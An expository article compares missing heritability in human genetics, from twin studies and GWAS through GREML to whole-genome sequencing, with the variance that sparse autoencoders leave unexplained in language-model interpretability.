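# Missing heritability and the unexplained remainder in neural network interpretability

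## The two gaps and the terms needed to compare them

Missing heritability is the gap between how much of the variation in a human trait appears to be inherited and how much geneticists can trace to particular differences in DNA. Height was the textbook case. Studies of relatives had put its heritability at 80 to 90 percent. In 2008, three teams scanned the genomes of large populations (more than 30,000 people in the biggest study) and found more than 40 DNA variants associated with height. Maher (2008) reported in *Personal genomes*, a news feature in *Nature*, that these variants together accounted for little more than 5 percent of that heritability.

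Research on neural network interpretability has a similar gap. Researchers break a network's internal activity into simpler pieces that a person can understand, but the pieces do not account for all of it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for Alibaba's language model Qwen-2.5-7B. By the usual score, their pieces explained 99.96 percent of the variation, but almost all of that variation lay along a single direction. Outside that direction, the pieces left 33 percent of the variation unexplained.

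The genetic gap has since narrowed a great deal. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a British health database. On average across 34 traits, the variants they measured captured about 88 percent of the heritability they estimated from relatives in the same database. Whether the network remainder will shrink similarly depends on what it consists of. It could be a very large number of pieces like those already found, or it could have a form that current tools cannot express at any size.

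### Variance and heritability

Both gaps are shares of variance, which is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. If adult heights in some population have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, their variance is 49. A rule that predicts each person's height with a mean squared error of 24.5 explains half of that variance, whether or not the rule describes a cause. The same arithmetic works for the lists of numbers inside a network, where the squared distances are summed over every entry in the list.

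A person's trait value can be written as a genetic part plus an environmental part. When the two parts are uncorrelated, their variances add, and heritability is the genetic variance divided by the total. Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability*, distinguish broad-sense heritability, which counts all the genetic variance, from narrow-sense heritability, which counts only the additive part, the part that a sum of one effect per variant can reproduce. Narrow-sense heritability leaves out dominance, where the effects of a gene's two copies do not simply add, and epistasis, where the effect of one gene depends on another.

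The additive part can be large even when the mechanism is pure interaction. Suppose half the population carries variant A, half independently carries variant B, and only people with both gain any height. The best-fitting sum of separate effects still captures two thirds of the genetic variance, by the formulas Lei and colleagues give for a trait that depends on the product of two genes. So a sum that fits well is only weak evidence that the underlying mechanism is additive.

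Heritability describes differences between people in a population. If height is 80 percent heritable, that does not mean 136 of someone's 170 centimetres came from their genes. Heritability also changes with people's surroundings. If every child ate the same diet, environmental variance would fall and heritability would rise without any change in DNA. Barry, Walker and colleagues (2022) therefore warn in *How to estimate heritability* that an estimate from one population may not apply to another.

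Long before anyone could read DNA cheaply, researchers estimated heritability from twins. Identical (monozygotic, MZ) twins start life with the same DNA, while fraternal (dizygotic, DZ) twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. Let h² be narrow-sense heritability and c² the share of variance that comes from surroundings the twins have in common. Then identical twins should correlate at r_MZ = h² + c² and fraternal twins at r_DZ = ½h² + c². Subtracting removes c² and leaves half of h², so

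h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ).

*Improving accuracy and precision of heritability estimation in twin studies* (Chen, Moraczewski and Taylor, 2025) derives the formula for estimating heritability from twin correlations. If identical twins correlate at 0.8 and fraternal twins at 0.5, heritability is 0.6. Shared surroundings account for another 0.2 of the variance, and measurement error and experiences the twins do not share account for the remaining 0.2. The formula works only if shared surroundings make identical twins no more alike than they make fraternal twins, which critics of twin studies dispute.

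### How a genome-wide association study adds up its hits

A DNA variant is a place in the genome where people differ, most often by a single letter. Geneticists call a single-letter variant a SNP (single-nucleotide polymorphism). Outside the sex chromosomes, everyone has two copies of each such place, one from each parent, so a person's genotype there is the number of copies, 0, 1 or 2, that have a given form. The frequency of that form is its share of all the copies in the population. Wainschtein and colleagues call a variant rare when its less common form makes up under 1 percent of the copies.

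A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests variants one at a time. For each variant, researchers fit a line relating the trait to the number of copies a person carries, and the slope β is the average change in the trait per extra copy. A study may run a million of these tests, and the usual one-in-twenty threshold would then produce about 50,000 false hits by chance. By convention, researchers therefore accept a variant only if its p-value is below 5 in 100 million. A variant with a real but small effect can easily miss that threshold.

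When a trait is measured in standard deviations, a variant whose counted form has frequency p and slope β explains 2p(1 − p)β² of the variance. With p = 0.3 and β = 0.05 standard deviations, which for height is about a third of a centimetre, that comes to 0.1 percent. Fifty such hits add up to about 5 percent if they lie far enough apart in the genome to be inherited independently; otherwise the sum counts the same signal twice.

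Geneticists can also fit all the measured variants at once, without deciding which of them matter. The share of variance captured this way is the SNP heritability, which lies between the share explained by the GWAS hits and the heritability estimated from relatives. Wainschtein and colleagues use "hiding" heritability for the gap between the GWAS hits and SNP heritability, and "still-missing" heritability for the gap between SNP heritability and pedigree heritability. Pedigree heritability is estimated from how trait similarity rises with relatedness among relatives of several degrees.

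### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The network has a stack of layers, and each layer passes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token to the next layer. These numbers are called activations. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 activations per token at each layer, and larger models have thousands.

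A single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are directions or other patterns in the activations that represent one property of the input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Their method assumes superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active at once, the slight overlaps cause little interference.

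A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small model that researchers train to undo superposition. It has a dictionary of directions, far more of them than there are dimensions. Given an activation vector x, it computes a strength for each feature in the dictionary,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the directions dᵢ:

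x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the following as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. The vector left over, x − x̂, is the SAE error, and its mean square as a share of the variance is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Some of this error is deliberate, because the penalty trades accuracy for fewer active features.

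The algebra closely resembles that of genetics. *Genetics and educational attainment* gives the usual simplified model of a trait, Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ + U, where xⱼ is the count at variant j, βⱼ its effect and U the environment. In an SAE, feature strengths replace the counts and directions replace the effects. But a geneticist reads the counts off the DNA and only has to estimate the effects, whereas an SAE has to learn strengths and directions together, and different runs learn different ones. In five language models, Delisle and Tan found that only 47 to 63 percent of the features in one dictionary had a close match in another that they trained on the same data from a different random start. A variant exists whether or not a study finds it, but it is an open question whether the same is true of many SAE features.

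Networks are easier to study in another respect. U includes diet, illness and luck, so geneticists need data from twins or other relatives to estimate how large the genetic sum should be. Researchers can record a network's activations exactly, with no environmental effects to separate out. They still have to decide which variance counts, as the 99.96 percent figure for Qwen shows.

### Loss, ablation and circuits

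Variance is a poor guide to a direction's importance, because a direction along which activations hardly vary may still determine the network's output. A second measure is cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. Researchers can feed x̂ to the rest of the network in place of x and measure how much the loss rises. They often report the result as loss recovered, the share of the prediction quality lost under ablation that the reconstruction restores.

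Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its activation with zero, an average or its value on another input, to measure its effect. Delisle and Tan set single SAE features to zero and recorded the rise in loss. In GPT-2, removing one feature could raise perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 17 percent. They found that most of the damage from removing the highest-ranked features arose because those features had been cancelling one another's side effects, and removing one left the others unbalanced. The effect of removing a component therefore need not equal what it contributes. Ablation is still an experiment, whereas in a GWAS geneticists only observe the variants that people happen to have.

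A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes circuits as features linked by weights. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) compares features to the variables of a computer program and circuits to the program itself. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure the share of the full model's performance that remains, called faithfulness. The share that is lost is the circuit's remainder.

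### Four sources of a remainder

The phrase "missing heritability" spread from the subtitle of Maher's feature of November 2008, "The case of the missing heritability". A widely cited review by Teri Manolio and colleagues, also in *Nature*, took it up the next year. Geneticists had a second name as well. *Methods for detecting associations between phenotype and aggregations of rare variants*, from 2011, attributes the adoption of the term "dark matter" to shortfalls like that of height, where about 50 known variants explained 5 percent of the variance against a heritability of about 80 percent. (Maher's 5 percent was a share of heritability and this one is a share of all variance. For height the two nearly coincide, but for a trait that is 20 percent heritable they would differ fivefold.)

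Interpretability researchers also borrowed the term "dark matter" from physics, but they use it in more than one sense. Engels and colleagues apply it to all the variance in activations that SAEs leave unexplained. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, used it more narrowly in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), for features too rare to extract. A dictionary of 13 million features included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, yet the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which would require at least a hundred times as many features.

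"Dark matter" names a shortfall without explaining it. In either field a remainder can come from four places:

1. Components too small to identify. Yang and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of the heritability for human height*, fitted 294,831 SNPs together and explained 45 percent of the variance in height, though few of those SNPs could have passed a GWAS threshold alone. The counterpart in a network is a feature that does occur in the SAE's training text but improves the reconstruction so little that a dictionary of limited size has no entry for it.

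2. Components never measured. The chips behind the early genome scans read only common variants, so a rare variant with no common neighbour to stand in for it was out of reach. Likewise, an SAE cannot learn a feature that never becomes active in its training text.

3. A total that somebody set wrongly. Twin studies put the heritability of common traits at 50 to 60 percent on average, and the geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that this is about double the true narrow-sense figure. If so, part of the genetic gap was never there. For Qwen the correction runs the other way: leaving the dominant direction out of the total turns a remainder of 0.04 percent into one of 33 percent.

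4. A model of the wrong form. Maher's example is a pair of genes that each add a centimetre to height alone and five centimetres together, which no sum of separate effects can reproduce. In networks the candidates include features that need several dimensions at once, such as the circular ones that Engels and colleagues cite from earlier work on the language models Mistral and Llama.

Some components are missing because they are too small to detect, and others because nobody has measured them. Both are cases of many tiny effects, and larger samples, fuller sequencing or bigger dictionaries should gradually find them. A model of the wrong form lacks structure that these improvements will not supply. Correcting a wrong total changes the size of the remainder without identifying any new components. These sources can be hard to separate in practice. Wainschtein and colleagues point out that interactions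 between variants may have inflated the heritability estimated from relatives, in which case a fault in the model's form appears as a total that is too high.

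## Common variants with effects too small to detect one by one

The first genome scans found so little mainly because they were too small. The scans of 2008 explained about 5 percent of the variance in height. A later scan of more than 180,000 people found 180 associated places in the genome and raised the share to just over 10 percent. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, none of the 180 explained more than 0.11 percent of the variance.

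### How many people a genome scan needs

Suppose a variant explains a share q² of the variance in a trait. A GWAS of N people estimates the variant's slope, divides the slope by its standard error and squares the result. If the variant has no effect, this test statistic averages 1. Visscher, Wray and colleagues (2017), in *10 Years of GWAS Discovery*, give the amount that a real effect adds on average:

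N·q² / (1 − q²).

When q² is tiny, this is almost exactly N·q². The usual threshold, a p-value of 5 in 100 million, corresponds to a slope 5.45 standard errors from zero, or a test statistic of 29.7. Chance pushes the estimated slope up as often as down, so a variant has even odds of passing when N·q² equals 29.7. The sample needed is therefore

N = 29.7 / q².

Detecting a variant at the 0.11 percent ceiling takes 27,000 people, slightly fewer than the biggest scan of 2008 had. Detecting one that explains 0.02 percent takes roughly 150,000, and one that explains 0.002 percent takes about 1.5 million. For an ordinary height variant whose counted form has a frequency of 0.3, explaining 0.02 percent means an effect of about 1.5 millimetres per copy, and 0.002 percent means about half a millimetre.

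The odds of detection also change abruptly with sample size. Imagine a trait with 1,000 variants that each explain 0.02 percent of the variance, or 20 percent in all. A scan of 30,000 people would find one or two of them on average. A scan of 150,000 would find about half, and a scan of 300,000 would find nearly all. Researchers can therefore find almost no variants for a trait for years and then find hundreds. Schizophrenia roughly followed this pattern. Visscher and colleagues date its first robust hit to 2009, from a sample of 3,000 cases, and by 2014 a study with 35,000 cases had found 108.

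Most scans also lose power because they usually measure a variant near the one that affects the trait, rather than the causal variant itself. Variants close together on a chromosome tend to pass from parent to child as a block, so they are correlated across people, a pattern called linkage disequilibrium. If the causal variant explains a fraction q² of the trait's variance, and r² is its squared correlation with the measured variant, then the measured variant explains only r²q². At an r² of one half, the scan needs twice as many people as it would if it measured the causal variant directly. Because r² can be high only when the two variants have similar frequencies, common variants are poor proxies for rare ones.

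### GREML: estimating the total without finding the variants

A short list of hits could mean that thousands of real effects fall below the threshold, or that there is little left to find. In 2010 Yang and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities for height with a method that geneticists call GREML (genomic-relatedness-based restricted maximum likelihood). The method relies on some pairs of unrelated people sharing slightly more DNA than others. If common variants affect height, pairs who share more of them should be a little closer in height.

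The method has five steps:

1. Put every variant on the same scale. If person j carries xᵢⱼ copies of variant i, and the counted form has frequency pᵢ, compute wᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − 2pᵢ) / √(2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). Each variant then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

2. For every pair of people j and k, multiply their scaled values at each variant and average the products over all M variants: Aⱼₖ = (1/M) Σᵢ wᵢⱼwᵢₖ. These numbers form the genetic relationship matrix A. A pair who share an average amount of DNA score 0, and a person compared with themselves scores about 1.

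3. Remove one person from any pair who score above a low cutoff. Yang and colleagues used 0.025, the level of distant cousins. Closer relatives might resemble each other because they grew up in similar homes.

4. Treat each person's trait as an average, plus a genetic part, plus everything else, and assume that the covariances between people follow Var(y) = Aσ²_g + Iσ²_e. Here y is the list of trait values, σ²_g the genetic variance and σ²_e the remaining variance. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so only the genetic term can make two different people alike.

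5. Find the values of σ²_g and σ²_e that best fit the observed traits, and compute σ²_g / (σ²_g + σ²_e). This share is the SNP heritability.

Yang and colleagues also showed the signal in a simpler way. For every pair of people in the sample, they took the squared difference in height, measured in standard deviations, and regressed it on the pair's relatedness. The fitted line had an intercept of 1.98 and a slope of −1.01, so a pair with a relatedness of 0.02 should have an average squared difference of about 1.96, against 2.00 for a pair at −0.02. That gap is far smaller than the noise in any one pair, but 3,925 people make 7.7 million pairs. The slope is minus twice the genetic variance, which implies that the variants account for about half the variance in height.

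GREML treats each variant's effect as a random draw from a normal distribution. It estimates only the variants' combined contribution, without identifying individual variants, so it can work with relatively few people. *Statistical Power to Detect Genetic (Co)Variance of Complex Traits Using SNP Data* reports that an 80 percent chance of detection requires about 2,300 people for a SNP heritability of 40 percent and about 8,900 for one of 10 percent. These figures assume the usual significance threshold of 0.05, which is appropriate because GREML makes a single test rather than the million or so in a GWAS.

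### What the 45 percent for height meant

Yang and colleagues based their estimate of 45 percent on 3,248 Australian adults and 677 sixteen-year-olds, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The variants that GWAS had identified by then explained about 5 percent.

In 2010, about 40 percentage points of the variance in height were "hiding", in Wainschtein and colleagues' terms. Another 35 or so, the difference between the SNP heritability and the 80 percent estimated from relatives, were "still missing". Larger samples can recover the hiding portion, because they bring more of the measured variants over the threshold, but they can't recover the missing portion. When Yang and colleagues re-ran GREML on subsets of their sample, the average estimate stayed the same and only its error grew. A million people typed on the same chips would therefore have given a more precise estimate of about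 45 percent.

Yang and colleagues suspected that much of the second gap came from causal variants that the chips did not read. To see how much heritability GREML could miss this way, they simulated a trait with a heritability of 0.8, using 2,000 of the real SNPs as its causes. GREML estimated 0.82 when those SNPs stayed in the data and 0.68 when they were removed. When the researchers instead chose only causal SNPs whose less common form had a frequency of 10 percent or less, and removed those, the estimate fell to 0.43. GREML had missed nearly half the heritability, although every simulated effect was additive.

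The corresponding corrections to the real data raised the estimate for height from 0.45 to 0.54 if the causal variants resembled those on the chip, and to 0.84 (standard error 0.16) if they all had frequencies below 10 percent. Less common variants could therefore account for the whole gap, but this result doesn't establish that they do.

Interpretability researchers would like an equivalent of GREML that could estimate how much SAE error consists of ordinary features without first training a dictionary large enough to find them. But step 2 requires an existing list of variants, and nobody has such a list for a network's features.

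### Objections to the method

Ancestry is the most obvious source of error in GREML. If a sample mixes people from two regions that differ in both DNA and diet, people from the same region will share more variants and also be closer in height, and the model will attribute the effect of diet to genes. Yang and colleagues adjusted for up to ten measures of ancestry, and their estimate changed little. They also computed relatedness separately from different chromosomes. Shared recent ancestors should raise relatedness on all chromosomes together, but Yang and colleagues found no correlation between chromosomes.

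*Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data* later analyzed 14,419 African American adults and estimated 44.7 percent for height, very close to the Australian figure, but cautioned that low levels of hidden relatedness could bias such estimates. Population structure does bias estimates for some traits. Wainschtein and colleagues found that fine-scale geography within the United Kingdom had significantly inflated their uncorrected estimates for educational attainment and reasoning test scores, and that the usual genetic measures of ancestry had not fully captured this effect. Estimates for most other traits hardly changed after correction.

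Mate choice can also distort the estimates. Tall people tend to have children with tall people, so height-raising variants occur together more often than they would by chance. Using sequenced genomes, Wainschtein and colleagues estimated the heritability of height at 0.86 with a regression on pairs, like the one described above, and at 0.70 after correcting for mate choice. GREML was much less sensitive to mate choice.

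Another objection is that real effects may not follow the distribution GREML assumes. In its basic form, the method assumes that variants explain the same amount of variance on average, whatever their frequency. This requires each copy of a variant at 1 percent frequency to have about five times the effect of a copy at 50 percent. Later versions sort variants into bins by frequency and by correlation with their neighbours, and give each bin its own variance. *Solving the missing heritability problem* points out that the estimates can still be biased if the effects within a bin are not normally distributed. Changing these assumptions can shift an estimate by a quarter or more, so estimates of SNP heritability are less certain than their standard errors suggest. But an error of that size would not explain the difference between 5 percent and 45 percent.

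Siddharth Krishna Kumar and colleagues went further, arguing on statistical grounds that GCTA, the software that runs GREML, could not produce "reliable or stable" estimates from the SNP data then available. In *GCTA-GREML accounts for linkage disequilibrium when estimating genetic variance from genome-wide SNPs* (2016), the method's defenders dismissed the claim as a misunderstanding of random-effect models, but the critics did not accept their reply. The dispute was fairly bitter. For height, at least, the estimate could be tested without resolving the statistical argument. If the 45 percent was real, a big enough GWAS should be able to find the variants behind it.

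### The height study of 5.4 million people

Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined 281 studies with 5.4 million participants, about three quarters of European ancestry. They tested nearly 1.4 million SNPs and found 12,111 independent associations. They also re-analysed earlier scans and smaller portions of their own data, which shows how the number of associations grew with sample size. All rows except the last use data from people of European ancestry.

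| People in the scan | Independent variants found | Share of the genome near a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 1,632,839 | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |
| 5,314,291 (all ancestries) | 12,111 | about 21% |

Yengo and colleagues then gave each person they had kept out of the scan a polygenic score, which is the sum of the person's variant counts weighted by the estimated effects. Scores built from the 12,111 variants explained about 40 percent of the variance in height among people of European ancestry. That is an average of 0.0033 percent per variant. By the formula above, a scan needs about 900,000 people for an even chance of detecting an effect that small, so the scans of 2008 were far too small to find most of these variants.

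A second score, built from about 1.1 million common SNPs whether or not they had passed the threshold, explained 44.7 percent of the variance in height. Yang and colleagues had estimated 45 percent twelve years earlier from fewer than 4,000 people. The agreement is good evidence for GREML, because the accuracy of a prediction in new people does not depend on whether GREML's assumptions hold. Regional differences could in principle inflate the accuracy of such a score, but they could not improve its predictions of height differences between siblings, and the score based on the identified variants explained about a third of the variance in height between siblings.

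Yengo and colleagues then asked where the SNP heritability lay. They marked all DNA within 35,000 letters of a hit, which gave 7,209 separate segments covering about 21 percent of the genome. They ran GREML with two relationship matrices, one for SNPs inside the segments and one for SNPs outside. The segments accounted for around 100 percent of the SNP heritability in people of European ancestry and more than 90 percent in the other groups. Segments drawn around random SNPs, matched for frequency and for correlation with their neighbours, accounted for only about 27 percent.

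For height, then, little hiding heritability remains. The 12,111 variants account for about 80 percent of the SNP heritability, and other variants close to them account for the rest. But a hit does not identify a cause, because the average segment is 90,000 letters long. One stretch near *ACAN*, a gene whose mutations cause short stature, contains 25 separate signals. The hits cluster around genes already known for disorders of skeletal growth. Their segments cover a fifth of the genome, whereas the broadest reading of the omnigenic model would eventually implicate nearly all of it.

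Later discoveries brought diminishing returns. Increasing the sample from 2.5 million to 4 million people of European ancestry added more than 2,800 variants but improved prediction by less than 2.7 percentage points. About 250,000 people were enough to identify the broad biological pathways, and the same groups of related genes came up at every sample size that Yengo and colleagues examined. The millions of extra participants mostly increased the variance explained and helped locate the variants, without revealing a different kind of biology.

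Forecasters had still underestimated how many variants the heritability was spread across. Earlier work had predicted that just over 3 million people would be enough to find 6,000 to 7,000 variants explaining more than 90 percent of the SNP heritability, but it took around 10,000 variants to explain 80 to 90 percent. Yengo and colleagues think the main reason was probably a wrong assumption about the distribution of effect sizes.

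### Why height is the favourable case

Height is highly heritable and easy to measure accurately, so researchers can pool hundreds of studies with little concern about whether they all measured the same thing. Few other traits are both so heritable and so easy to measure. Wainschtein and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 traits in which common SNPs explained about 9 percent of the variance on average, ranging from 5 to 49 percent. For reliably measured personality traits, *Personality Genomics* gives a range of about 5 to 15 percent and a median of about 10 percent.

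When the same number of variants accounts for less heritability, each one is harder to detect. If 10,000 variants contributed equally to a SNP heritability of 45 percent, a study would need about 660,000 people to have a 50 percent chance of detecting any given variant. With a SNP heritability of 10 percent, it would need about 3 million. Studies of disease can also be short of patients. When a disorder affects one person in a thousand, 100,000 cases would be every patient in a population of 100 million, and Visscher and colleagues expected such samples to take many years to collect.

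Yengo and colleagues roughly projected that reaching the same 80 to 90 percent saturation for other traits would take samples of 10 million people for inflammatory bowel disease, 35 million for schizophrenia and 50 million for body-mass index. They assumed that earlier forecasts were off by the same proportion for every trait, so these figures indicate scale at best. Wainschtein and colleagues note that, for most traits, the variance explained by identified variants is still substantially below the SNP heritability.

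Even for height, the map is nearly complete only for people of European ancestry. The score that explains 40 percent of the variance among them explains only about 10 percent among people of mostly African ancestry. Yengo and colleagues estimate that differences in variant frequencies and linkage disequilibrium could account for up to 84 percent of that loss, which suggests that the underlying causes are largely the same but the measured variants track them less closely. In every group, the study covered mostly common variants. It brought the share of variance explained by identified variants close to the SNP heritability, but it did not narrow the gap that Yang and colleagues had found between SNP heritability and the estimates from relatives.

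## Rare variants and whole-genome sequencing

The direct way to test whether unmeasured variants explain the gap between SNP heritability and the estimates from relatives was to sequence whole genomes. But estimating the contribution of rare variants precisely takes hundreds of thousands of people, and heritability studies had nowhere near that many sequenced genomes until the UK Biobank sequenced almost all of its participants.

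### Why genotyping chips miss rare variants

A genotyping chip tests several hundred thousand preselected places in the genome, mostly ones where variation is common. Geneticists fill in many of the untested places by imputation. They look in a reference set of sequenced genomes for people with a similar pattern of nearby variants, and infer that the person tested carries the same variants in between. This works well for common variants, but a variant that one person in 5,000 carries may be absent from the reference set, and nearby variants are poor predictors of who carries it.

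There is a mathematical limit on how well a common variant can stand in for a rare one. If the rare form has frequency p₁ and the common variant's less common form has frequency p₂, and the two tend to occur together, their squared correlation cannot exceed

p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)).

For frequencies of 0.1 percent and 10 percent, the limit is 0.009, so even in the best case the common variant captures less than 1 percent of the variance that the rare one explains.

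Most human variants are rare. *Sequencing of 53,831 diverse genomes from the NHLBI TOPMed Program* reports more than 400 million variants. Of these, 97 percent had a frequency below 1 percent, and 46 percent appeared in only one person. The UK Biobank Whole-Genome Sequencing Consortium (2025), in *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*, found about 1.5 billion variants, nearly 19 times as many as imputation had supplied. Adding more people revealed no additional common variants, but the number of the rarest variants was still rising at the full sample size.

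Exome sequencing is cheaper, but it would not have settled the question because it reads only the 2 to 3 percent of the genome in exons, which include the protein-coding parts of genes. Wainschtein and colleagues found that coding variants account for 21 percent of the heritability due to rare variants. That is a large share for under 1 percent of the variants they analysed, but noncoding variants account for the other 79 percent.

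### Large effects in few people

A variant with frequency p and effect β per copy explains 2p(1 − p)β² of the variance, which is almost exactly 2pβ² when the variant is rare. A variant ten times rarer therefore needs an effect about three times as large to explain the same amount.

The strongest association that Wainschtein and colleagues found is a short deletion in the gene *ASGR1*. It has a frequency of 0.8 percent, so about one person in 60 carries it, and each copy raises the blood level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase by 1.43 standard deviations. The formula gives 2 × 0.008 × 0.992 × 1.43², or about 3 percent of the variance, which is a very large share for a single variant.

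A variant with a frequency of 0.01 percent and an effect of 2 standard deviations per copy explains just 0.08 percent of the variance in a trait across the population, because only one person in 5,000 carries it. Yet if the trait were height, each copy would add or subtract about 14 centimetres, which any carrier would notice.

Real effects on height at such frequencies are usually smaller. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (Hawkes, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports an insertion with a frequency of 0.014 percent that changes height by 3.8 centimetres per copy. If height has a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the insertion explains about 0.008 percent of the variance. A common variant with a frequency of 30 percent would explain as much if it changed height by one millimetre per copy.

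Rare variants are also hard to detect. In a GWAS of 450,000 people, a variant with a frequency of 0.01 percent has about 90 carriers. At the threshold that Wainschtein's team used, a p-value of 5 in a billion, the study would have a 50 percent chance of detecting it only if its effect were about 0.6 standard deviations, or more than 4 centimetres of height. Researchers can partly get around this by testing the rare variants in one gene or stretch of DNA together. Hawkes and colleagues did this for a non-coding stretch at the start of *FGF18*, where individual rare variants had estimated effects ranging from −2.9 to +6.7 centimetres. The seven common variants already known near the same gene change height by less than 3 millimetres each.

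The arithmetic is much the same for a sparse autoencoder. If a feature is active at a fixed strength a on a fraction p of tokens, it contributes p(1 − p)a² to the variance of the activations. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 could therefore determine what the network does on that token while barely changing the fraction of variance unexplained.

### The study of 347,630 genomes

In a study published online in *Nature* in November 2025, Wainschtein and colleagues started with 490,542 UK Biobank genomes. They kept people of European ancestry and excluded close relatives, which left 347,630 people. They then analysed 40.6 million single-letter variants and short insertions and deletions with frequencies above 0.01 percent.

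They estimated heritability with GREML, sorting the variants into eight groups (four frequency bands, each split in two by correlation with neighbouring variants) so that the model could fit rare and common variants separately. They also adjusted for 240 measures of ancestry and for where in the country people were born, using 100 geographic clusters.

For comparison they needed an estimate from relatives. Published twin studies used other populations and often measured traits differently, so the team built its own benchmark from 171,446 pairs of relatives within the UK Biobank. For most traits, they modelled the covariance between relatives i and j as

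cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = πᵢⱼσ²_A + πᵢⱼ²σ²_NA.

Here πᵢⱼ is the pair's measured relatedness, σ²_A is the additive genetic variance, and σ²_NA is the variance from non-additive genetic effects and from shared environment, to the extent that it follows relatedness. From siblings (relatedness of about 0.5) to first cousins (about 0.125), the additive term falls to a quarter and the other term to a sixteenth. The researchers can therefore estimate how much of the similarity between relatives is additive from how steeply it declines with relatedness. Pedigree heritability is σ²_A as a share of the total variance. For height, educational attainment and a reasoning test, the researchers used a different model that allows for people choosing partners similar to themselves.

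Of the 88 percent of pedigree heritability that the sequenced variants captured on average, common variants contributed 68 percentage points and rare variants 20. The average conceals wide differences between traits:

| Trait | Heritability from relatives | Heritability from sequencing | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell count | 0.319 | 0.324 | 102% |
| Haemoglobin concentration | 0.272 | 0.272 | 100% |
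| LDL cholesterol | 0.239 | 0.228 | 95% |
| Body-mass index | 0.392 | 0.339 | 86% |
| Height | 0.882 | 0.709 | 80% |
| Number of children | 0.152 | 0.075 | 49% |
| Telomere length | 0.377 | 0.127 | 34% |

For 15 traits with fairly precise pedigree estimates of heritability, Wainschtein and colleagues found no significant difference between those estimates and the ones from whole-genome sequencing. They concluded that the heritability of these traits may no longer be missing. The test isn't very sensitive, though, because the pedigree estimates have standard errors of nearly 0.03. For a trait with a heritability of 0.3, about a fifth of the heritability could be missing without the difference being significant.

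The 88 percent is also an average of 34 ratios, nine of which exceed 100 percent, presumably because of chance errors in the estimates. Dividing the average heritability estimated from sequencing, 0.284, by the average estimated from relatives, 0.335, gives 85 percent. By either calculation, the sequenced variants account for most of the heritability estimated from relatives.

Height and telomere length are the clearest exceptions. For height, sequencing captured far more than the 45 percent of variance that Yang and colleagues obtained from chips, but a gap of 17 percentage points remains. Children inherit telomeres, the repetitive caps at the ends of chromosomes, directly from their parents, so relatives may have telomeres of similar length for reasons that the study's variants would not reflect.

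The large sample made these comparisons possible. Earlier estimates from the TOPMed project used about 25,000 people and put the heritability of height at 0.68, with a standard error of 0.10. The 95 percent confidence interval was about 0.48 to 0.88, which was compatible with rare variants contributing almost nothing or accounting for all the missing heritability. The new estimate of 0.709 has a standard error of 0.006. For body-mass index, the estimate rose from 0.30 to 0.339 and its standard error fell from 0.10 to 0.009. GREML gains precision quickly as the sample grows because it compares pairs of people, and a sample 14 times as large contains nearly 200 times as many pairs.

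### Accounting for heritability without locating it

To find out which variants account for these totals, Wainschtein and colleagues also ran a GWAS of each trait in up to 452,618 people, including the relatives they had left out before. They found 11,243 associations with common variants and 886 with rare ones. On average, these explain 31 percent of the heritability due to common variants and only 11 percent of that due to rare variants. Together they explain about a quarter of the heritability captured by the sequence data.

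The share of rare-variant heritability traced to specific variants depends on the trait. For LDL cholesterol, 41 rare variants explain 1 percent of the variance, which is more than a third of the rare-variant heritability. The team checked this in about 67,000 people from another cohort and got nearly the same figure. At the low end, the identified variants for some traits explain 0.2 percent of the rare-variant heritability. Of the rare variants the team found, 64 percent had frequencies above 0.1 percent, which is the more common end of the range.

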